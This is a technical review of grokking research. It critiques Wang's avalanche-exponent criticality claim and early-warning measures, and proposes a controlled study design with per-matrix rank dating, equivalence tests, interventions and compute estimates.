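XOR is a poor second example of grokking. It has only four input patterns and the network trains on all of them, so there is no test set and no delayed generalisation. Wang regards this as an advantage, since it isolates the change in the gradients from the gap between training and test data. But a crossing that also accompanies an ordinary jump in training accuracy would be a sign of abrupt learning in general.

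Pure noise also gives *D* = 1, the supposed critical value. Wang accepts this and sets a stricter criterion, that *D* must cross 1 at the time of grokking rather than merely stay near it. The data meet that criterion only roughly. At the onset of grokking (99% test accuracy), *D* was already 0.89 ± 0.03 for *p* = 59 and 0.91 ± 0.03 for *p* = 47, so both groups of networks had crossed earlier. The crossing also does not appear when Wang plots *D* against the training epoch, only when each run's time is rescaled by its own grokking time. Wang has a sound reason to rescale, because grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs and comparing networks at the same epoch would mix those before and after the transition. But one fit can then combine a network at epoch 15 with another at epoch 1,500, so a difference due to training time can look like a difference due to size.

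Wang argues that the opposite directions rule out an artefact of one task. But they do not suggest attraction, because XOR starts 0.10 below the supposed attractor, *D* = 1, and ends 0.20 above it. Wang also describes *D* = 1 as a boundary between two phases, which fits the numbers better, but a boundary that systems cross is not an attractor. If *D* is the exponent that should be universal, it should match across the two tasks, but it differs both before and after grokking.

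Wang's controls address some other doubts. Leaving out any one intermediate width moved *D* by less than 0.02, and leaving out an extreme one moved it by at most 0.08, so the result doesn't depend on any single network size. In the original XOR experiments, the redistributed gradients also trained the network, which turned each update by about 30°, so Wang repeated the measurement on copies of the gradients that were not used in training. *D* changed by up to 0.14 in modular addition and 0.11 in XOR, which is as large as the departures from 1 of about 0.1. *D* stayed above 1 in transformers that never grokked, but Wang drew those from all available widths and the grokked ones from six. Since *D* is a slope across widths, both groups should have had the same widths.

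### What moves the avalanche exponent

The random graph ignores the network's wiring, so two weights that feed the same hidden unit are no more likely to be neighbours than two from opposite ends of the network. Wang replies that *D* stayed near 0.99 on five kinds of graph, but that test used independent Gaussian gradients, which have no structure to detect. If the graph's nodes are labelled at random, shuffling real gradients among them cannot change the avalanches on average either. *D* then depends only on how large the gradients are, not on which weights they belong to.

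The rules of the avalanche also force *D* towards 1 in large networks. The threshold activates a tenth of the weights in the first round, so *s* is at least *N*/10. There are at most 20 rounds, so *s* cannot exceed 20*N*. Between these bounds, *s* must grow in proportion to *N* as networks get larger, whatever the gradients are. Over a limited range of sizes *D* can differ from 1, but the trend it describes is modest. For the transformers, a *D* of 1.12 means that the avalanche per weight is 41% larger in the widest network than in the narrowest, and a *D* of 0.92 means that it is 20% smaller.

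Language models behave as this argument predicts. Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, found *D* = 0.988 ± 0.015 in one family of models and 0.996 ± 0.009 in another, with no localised crossing. They say they are not claiming a universal crossing pattern, and that a value near 1 does not by itself establish criticality.

A change in the balance between matrices could produce the crossing in modular addition. An avalanche's size mostly reflects how long large gradients take to decay. If we ignore what a gradient receives from its neighbours, one at twice the threshold is active for two rounds and one at ten times the threshold for seven. *D* therefore depends on how the spread of gradient sizes varies with width. The mix of matrices also varies with width: Wang's parameter counts imply that the embedding and output matrices together hold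 43% of the weights in the narrowest transformer and 13% in the widest.

Suppose that all gradients are independent Gaussians, but those in the embedding and output matrices are five times as large as the rest. A rough calculation that counts only the decay then gives a *D* of about 1.2 across Wang's six widths. If they are instead one-fifth as large as the rest, *D* is about 0.97. So *D* could fall from above 1 to below it because the gradients in these two matrices shrank relative to the others during training, without any matrix approaching a critical point. We can't tell whether this happened in Wang's networks, because the published exponents were calculated from all the weights together.

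### Computing an exponent for each matrix

None of these methods compares parameter subsets. Bi and colleagues' order parameter measures hidden activity, which depends on many matrices. Chen and colleagues combine each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one norm, which merges their network's two matrices. Even a perfect match of exponents between architectures would reveal little about the individual parts of a network. Exponents are universal because they are insensitive to microscopic details, such as which matrix changes first.

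Wang's method could compare parts if the exponent were fitted to each matrix separately. The experiment would run as follows.

1. Train networks of at least six widths and save the gradient of every matrix at the same stages of training.
2. Run the avalanches within one matrix at a time, with that matrix's own number of entries as *N* and its own threshold.
3. Use a graph that follows the wiring, for example by linking weights that enter or leave the same unit.
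4. Shuffle the gradients within the matrix many times and recompute *D*. This keeps their number and sizes and destroys their arrangement.
5. Draw the same number of gradients at random from the whole network, shuffle them and compute *D* again.

Shuffling the gradients within a matrix tests whether their arrangement matters, and the random draws test whether the matrix differs from the network as a whole. If every matrix's *D* departed from its shuffled values and crossed 1 within a stated window, the result would support a signature common to all parts. If the pooled exponent crossed 1 while each matrix stayed near its shuffled value, the shifting balance between matrices would be the better explanation. A crossing in only one matrix would contradict the claim that every subset shows the signature.

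The exponent would be less precise for the embedding than for a square attention matrix. As the width increases from 24 to 128, a 59-column embedding grows from 1,416 entries to 7,552, about fivefold, while a square attention matrix grows 28-fold. The embedding's range is half as long on a logarithmic scale, so its exponent would have twice the error if the scatter were equal. Wider networks would reduce the error, but the limits on *s* would also push every exponent closer to 1. Replacing the fixed 10% threshold with, for instance, a multiple of the median gradient would remove the lower limit.

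Wang and Du already use shuffled gradients as a control, with one shuffle per checkpoint. Their first family of language models comes with public gradients for three types of matrix: the attention value and output matrices and the second matrix of each MLP. They pooled all 36 matrices in each model. Refitting the three types separately would need no new training and would show whether *D* differs between them, though it could not test grokking.

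## Designing the full test

Claims 1 to 4 are that every part of a network shows the signature, that the parts change at the same time, that one cause drives the changes, and that the result holds in other architectures and tasks. One study could test all four if its design allows each claim to fail. The test that Fourier concentration passed did not allow for failure.

### A measure that rises with or without grokking

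Fourier concentration, the measure behind the false alarms of Mehendale and Chopra, scores how close a hidden unit's weights are to a single wave. They take the Fourier transform of the unit's weights, scale the magnitudes $\hat w(f)$ so that their squares sum to 1, and compute

$$\sum_{f=0}^{p-1}\hat w(f)^4$$

They then average the score over the units. A pure wave splits its power equally between the frequencies $f$ and $p-f$, so it scores $(1/2)^2+(1/2)^2 = 1/2$. Unstructured weights score 0.02 to 0.03. They apply the same formula to the transformer's embedding.

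The alarm goes off when the score rises three standard deviations above its baseline average. The table includes only runs in which grokking began after the baseline period.

| Network | Baseline steps | Grokking runs with an early alarm | Non-grokking runs with an alarm | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| MLP | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| MLP | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
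| Transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Transformer | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |

In a study of the grokking runs alone, the alarm would have looked like a perfect early-warning signal. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, evaluates such a result by dividing how often it appears when the hypothesis is true by how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. Here the ratio is 1, so the alarm does not help predict whether a network will grok. The ratio is 1.6 for the output-based alarm of Wang and colleagues, which went off in 80% of grokking runs and 50% of the others.

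*Phantom Evidence* also argues that a negative control must go through the whole analysis, including any selection of results. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the MLP. Only one, the gradient norm with a 5,000-step baseline, gave an early alarm in every grokking run and none in the five controls. With a 2,500-step baseline, the same measure raised an alarm in all five controls. They call the result exploratory. Five controls are too few to support a stronger claim, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarm in any of them. To account for trying 63 combinations, a researcher could shuffle which runs count as grokking, repeat all 63 analyses, and see how often at least one gives an equally good result.

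### What to fix before training

The thresholds below are proposals. A pilot with ten seeds per architecture could revise them, after which they should stay fixed.

1. **Predictions.** For claim 1, the effective rank of every part falls by at least 20 percentage points more than in the controls, counted from step 4,000. For claim 2, the average gap between the midpoints of any two parts is under 500 steps, a sixth of the time that test accuracy takes to rise in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. For claim 3, changing the proposed cause moves the midpoint of every part by more than 500 steps. For claim 4, the second architecture gives the same verdicts.
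2. **Models.** The study trains a one-layer transformer and an MLP on addition modulo 97. Both use cross-entropy, with the optimiser settings tuned separately for each. After the pilot, each architecture gets 30 new seeds. Ootani shows the risk of using fewer: single runs had suggested that one task was beyond the network, that the thread count decided whether it grokked, and that a graphics card suppressed grokking. None of these explanations survived repeated runs.
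3. **Parts.** The transformer has eight: $W_E$, $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$, $W_U$ and the product $W_OW_V$ for each of four heads. The query–key products stay out of the rank tests because the input format already limits them to one direction per head. Head 1 in one seed has no special relation to head 1 in another, so the study numbers the heads by the final size of their products.
4. **Measures.** Effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, dates each change. The output count then tests whether the network needs fewer directions.
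5. **Checkpoints.** The study saves the weights every 100 steps up to step 30,000 and every 500 steps up to step 100,000. Rounding each date up to the next checkpoint adds an error to the gap between two dates, with a standard deviation of 41 steps at a spacing of 100 and 102 steps at 250.

The baseline step matters as much as the spacing. *ILDR* (2026), which tests a ratio of distances between and within classes as an early sign of grokking, compares several measures with their values at step 3,000. At its learning rate and weight decay, the initial weights' contribution shrinks to about 5% of its original size by that step and 2% by step 4,000. A measure sensitive to what remains would still be drifting when its baseline was set.

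### What each control excludes

| Control | Artefact it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Changes that come with fitting any data | Random labels may be harder to fit |
| No weight decay | Changes that training produces without decay | Direct effects of decay on the weights |
| Memorising runs at the same step and decay | Effects of training time and decay | Early and late seeds may differ in other ways |
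| Synthetic weight paths | Patterns common to smooth, shrinking paths | Effects of training all parts on one loss |
| Shuffled weights | Effects of the sizes of the weights alone | A few huge weights survive shuffling |
| A planted change in one matrix | One part's change appearing in another's measurements | Changes unlike the planted one |

**Random labels** leave no rule to discover, so the network can only memorise. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, the effective rank of the first matrix fell by 1.1% with random labels and by 10.5% in runs that grokked. The comparison is imperfect because the networks with random labels ended at 84% training accuracy instead of 100%. A better one would use a network large enough to fit both sets of labels.

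**Runs without weight decay** are easy to produce, but they differ from grokking runs both in weight decay and in whether the network groks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain, and this measure separated decay from no decay better than it separated grokking from memorisation. In networks trained by backpropagation with Adam, it was lower at epoch 300 in every grokking run than in every run without decay. But one group that grokked, at a weight decay of 0.0001, averaged 31.3, higher than some configurations elsewhere in the study that only memorised.

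**Memorising runs compared at the same step** avoid this if they also have the same weight decay. At step 5,000, before any of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had generalised, about 74 directions held 99% of the squared norm of $W_{in}$ in the runs that later grokked, and 75 did in the one that never grokked. At weaker decays of 0.3 and 0.1, it took 92 and 113 directions. A comparison with the weaker-decay runs would have found a large difference before grokking had begun.

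Some of those controls might also have grokked with more training. In Xu's two-task networks, addition took 2.1 times as long to grok when weight decay was lowered from 1 to 0.3, and 7.3 times as long when it was lowered to 0.1. Multiplying the average onset in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers by these factors gives a predicted onset of about step 25,000 at a decay of 0.3 and step 88,000 at 0.1. Their training stopped at step 25,000, when test accuracy at a decay of 0.3 had already risen to between 9% and 13%.

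Seeds that grok late provide a closer match, because they can act as controls until their own onset. In the comparison at step 10,000, the networks that had generalised needed 45% fewer directions for $W_{in}$, 48% fewer for $W_out$ and 42% fewer for $W_U$, but only 18% fewer for $W_E$. All four matrices therefore changed with grokking itself, and the embedding changed least on this measure.

**Synthetic paths** are most important as controls for measures of the trajectory. The random walks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* do not include weight decay, so the full test would also shrink the synthetic weights at every step. These paths are a weak control for effective rank, because random steps spread across all directions and keep the rank high.

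**Shuffling the entries of a matrix** gives a better baseline for rank. It keeps every weight but destroys their arrangement, so a low rank that survives shuffling comes from the sizes of the weights. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) counts anomalies in the shuffled spectrum of each layer. Without weight decay, its MLP had none after 100,000 or a million steps. After ten million, when test accuracy had declined again, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. The shuffled baseline can therefore contain anomalies itself, so the full test should plot its spectrum too.

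A measure may also just track the weight norm. Wang and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights caused 3.8 times as much disruption in periods when their signal was high as when it was low. When they sorted the same experiments by weight norm, the ratio was 0.41, which is the opposite ordering, so the norm could not explain the result.

### Planting a change in one matrix

Controls without grokking can reveal false positives. To test whether the analysis attributes a real change to the right matrix, the researcher also needs a case where the matrix that changed is already known.

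The analysis can be tested on checkpoints from a run that only memorised, after editing $W_{in}$ so that its weaker singular directions fade between steps 10,000 and 13,000. The edit leaves every other matrix as it was. The analysis should detect a change in $W_{in}$ with a midpoint near step 11,500, and no change in the other matrices.

The output count could fail this test. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *A* and then by *B*, with

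$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are spread equally in both directions, deleting the weaker direction of *A* changes the outputs by 62%, so the output count of *A* is 2. If the second diagonal entry of *B* then falls from 1 to 0.05, the same deletion changes the outputs by only 4%, and the output count of *A* drops to 1 even though *A* has not changed. The effective rank of *A* stays the same, which is why the study uses effective rank to date the changes.

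This effect could explain some of the agreement between the output counts of $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$ in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. It cannot explain everything, because the embedding's output count stayed high for almost another 900 steps and the matrices also lost effective rank.

The researcher should plant other patterns too: no change, a simultaneous change in all eight parts, and two changes 800 steps apart. Truong built nine such artificial cases, including runs that end too early, a rank that rises again after falling, tied values and heavy noise. Each case specifies the correct verdict and the reason for it. During development, one version of the program returned the verdict that grokking and compression followed a single clock, even though the correlation behind that verdict was undefined. The tests caught the error because they required a valid statistic as well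 as the expected wording.

### Why finding no difference does not show uniformity

Suppose two matrices change 800 steps apart on average, and the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 500 steps. A study with three seeds would find no significant difference about two-thirds of the time. A researcher who then reported that the matrices change together would be wrong because the sample was too small.

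No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. In equivalence testing, a researcher instead states the smallest difference that would matter and tests whether the true difference is smaller. The usual procedure, described in the primer *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 500 steps, one test has to reject a gap of −500 or below, and the other a gap of +500 or above.

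If each test uses a 5% error rate, the procedure gives the same answer as a 90% confidence interval, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out. The parts count as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. For an average gap $\bar d$ with standard deviation *s* over *n* seeds, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where *t* depends on the number of seeds. With *s* = 500:

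| Seeds | Interval | Average gaps that establish equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±843 | None |
| 5 | ±477 | Below 23 steps |
| 15 | ±227 | Below 273 steps |
| 30 | ±155 | Below 345 steps |

Three seeds are too few to establish equivalence, even if the measured gap is exactly zero. With 15 seeds, an average gap of 100 steps gives an interval from −127 to 327, which establishes equivalence. A gap of 900 steps gives 673 to 1,127, which refutes it. A gap of 400 steps gives 173 to 627, which neither establishes nor refutes equivalence, although the gap would be significantly different from zero in a conventional test.

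Mehendale and Chopra did not run an equivalence test, but their published averages and standard deviations allow a rough one. The standard deviation of the gap between the times two matrices change is at most the sum of their standard deviations. Even at this maximum, the 90% intervals for the gaps between $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$ all lie within 440 steps of zero, so by output count these three matrices change at the same time to within 500 steps. By the same method, the gap between $W_{out}$ and the embedding is at least 725 steps, so claim 2 fails for the four together. The 500-step tolerance was chosen after seeing the data, and the output count can spread changes between matrices, so the study would need to repeat both results with effective rank.

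The parts can change at different times in individual runs even if their average times are equivalent. If the true average gap were zero and the standard deviation 500 steps, about a third of runs would still have gaps of more than 500 steps in one direction or the other. The study should also report this share.

### Eight parts and several measures

Eight parts form 28 pairs. Testing each pair for a difference at the 5% level would give a 76% chance of at least one false positive if all the parts changed together and the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the 28 tests, which lowers the threshold for each pair to 0.0018. Mehendale and Chopra applied the correction to nine tests in their replication, and one result with a p-value of 0.013 was no longer significant.

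The equivalence test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because Claim 2 passes only if all 28 pairs pass, so adding pairs makes a false pass less likely. But it also makes Claim 2 less likely to pass when it is true. With 15 seeds and a true gap of zero, each pair has about a 96% chance of passing, but if the pairs were independent, the chance that all 28 pass would be only about 30%. With 30 seeds, the chance that all 28 pass is above 99%, so the test uses 30.

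Using three versions of rank and two ways of dating each change would turn 28 comparisons into 168, and a researcher could find support for either answer among them. The study therefore bases its verdict on the midpoint of the change in effective rank and reports everything else as secondary.

### Interventions on one part and on all of them

For claim 3, the researcher returns each run to its checkpoint at step 5,000 and continues it under different treatments.

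- **Final values.** Replace one matrix with its own values from the end of the same run, rescaled to its current norm, and hold it there. Because the values come from the same run, they use the same coordinates and frequencies as the other matrices would have reached.
- **Sham.** Replace the matrix with one that has the same singular values as the first treatment but random directions. Any effect that both treatments share comes from the spectrum or the disturbance, not from what the matrix has learned.
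- **Weaker decay.** Lower the weight decay from 1 to 0.3 for the whole network. A cut to 0.5 might be too small, since it delayed addition by only 22% in Xu's two-task networks.

The researcher then determines when the change occurs in each of the other parts. If the treatment replaces the matrix with a factorised one, the sham treatment should use the same factorisation.

The sham can follow the control in Verma, which clipped the weights to a matching norm instead of resetting attention heads. Resetting the heads changed how much they later differed from one another by 1.19 standard deviations across ten pairs of runs. Clipping had no such effect, so the effect of resetting came from the loss of the heads' learned patterns, not from the change in weight size.

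Some treated runs will never grok. Leaving them out would make a harmful treatment look less harmful than it is, so the analysis should rank them as later than every run that grokked.

### From results to conclusions

| Timing | Controls and planted cases | Interventions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps are stable across runs, whatever their size | Pass | Weaker decay delays every part; final values in one part do not advance the rest | Common driver |
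| One part changes first | Pass | Its final values advance the rest; theirs do not advance it | One leading part |
| Gaps vary widely between runs | Pass | Each part responds only when the treatment changes that part | Separate processes |
| Any order | Pass | Final values in any part advance the others | Parts that depend on each other |
| Any order | Controls show the same change, or the analysis misplaces a planted one | Any | Artefact of the measure |
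| Intervals overlap the tolerance | Pass | Effects no larger than the sham's | No conclusion |

The fourth pattern is plausible because donor embeddings and donor unembeddings each shortened the delay in Jia's transplants. It would be evidence against a single part leading the others, but it would not identify a common driver.

When the researcher measures gaps from the onset, an error in dating the onset can make the matrices seem coordinated. If the onset is dated 250 steps too late in one run, every matrix in that run appears 250 steps early. Subtracting one matrix's date from another's removes the shared error. To test whether the matrices share more than the timing of grokking, the researcher can align the runs by onset and compare gaps between matrices in the same run with gaps between matrices from different runs. For $W_{out}$ and $W_U$, the published spreads imply that the gap would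 have a standard deviation of about 500 steps if the two varied independently. A much smaller spread within runs would suggest a closer link, once the researcher had ruled out errors in the onset.

### What published studies already do

| Study | Requirements it meets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra | Dates for four matrices in the same runs, memorising and random-label controls, new seeds | No equivalence test; no dates for other matrices during interventions |
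| Truong | Predictions fixed in advance, nine artificial cases, two architectures | Lags for the embedding only; no intervention on a single matrix |
| *Early-Warning Signals* | Synthetic paths, runs without decay, three task families | About three seeds per setting; no random push of equal size |
| Verma | Random labels, a sham matched for norm, four architectures | No dates for separate weight matrices |
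| Wang and colleagues | Fixed alarm rule, new seeds, false-alarm rates | Measures outputs, not matrices |
| Ootani | Many seeds, paired runs, a fixed numerical environment | Measures whether networks grok, not how their parts change |

None of these six studies meets every requirement. Mehendale and Chopra come closest on timing, and Truong comes closest on fixing and testing the analysis. Ootani comes closest to an equivalence result. When the thread count or device changed, the 95% interval for the difference in the share of runs that grokked lay within 10 percentage points of zero. None of the six changes one matrix and then measures when the others respond, which is the evidence claim 3 needs most.

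### Runs and storage

| Runs | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 10 |
| Main test on new seeds | 30 | 30 |
| Random labels, no decay, and too little data to grok (15 each) | 45 | 45 |
| Final values and sham, 15 seeds for each matrix | 120 | 60 |
| Weaker decay | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **220** | **160** |

The transformer interventions cover $W_E$, $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$, and the MLP has two matrices. Tuning the two architectures would add some runs.

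The transformer's roughly 222,000 weights take up 0.9 MB at four bytes each. A run with 440 checkpoints needs about 390 MB, and all the transformer runs together need 86 GB. The MLP, with 37,000 weights, adds about 10 GB. Saving the optimiser's running averages at every checkpoint would triple these figures, but the study needs them only at step 5,000, where the interventions begin.

If a training step takes 3 milliseconds, a run of 100,000 steps takes five minutes, and all 380 runs take about 32 hours on one graphics card. Computing the output counts could take longer than the training. Testing every possible number of directions in all eight parts requires up to 579 passes through the test set per checkpoint, or 255,000 per transformer run. Computing the counts at every fifth checkpoint reduces this to 51,000. Effective rank needs no test data, so it can still be computed at every checkpoint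 to date the changes.
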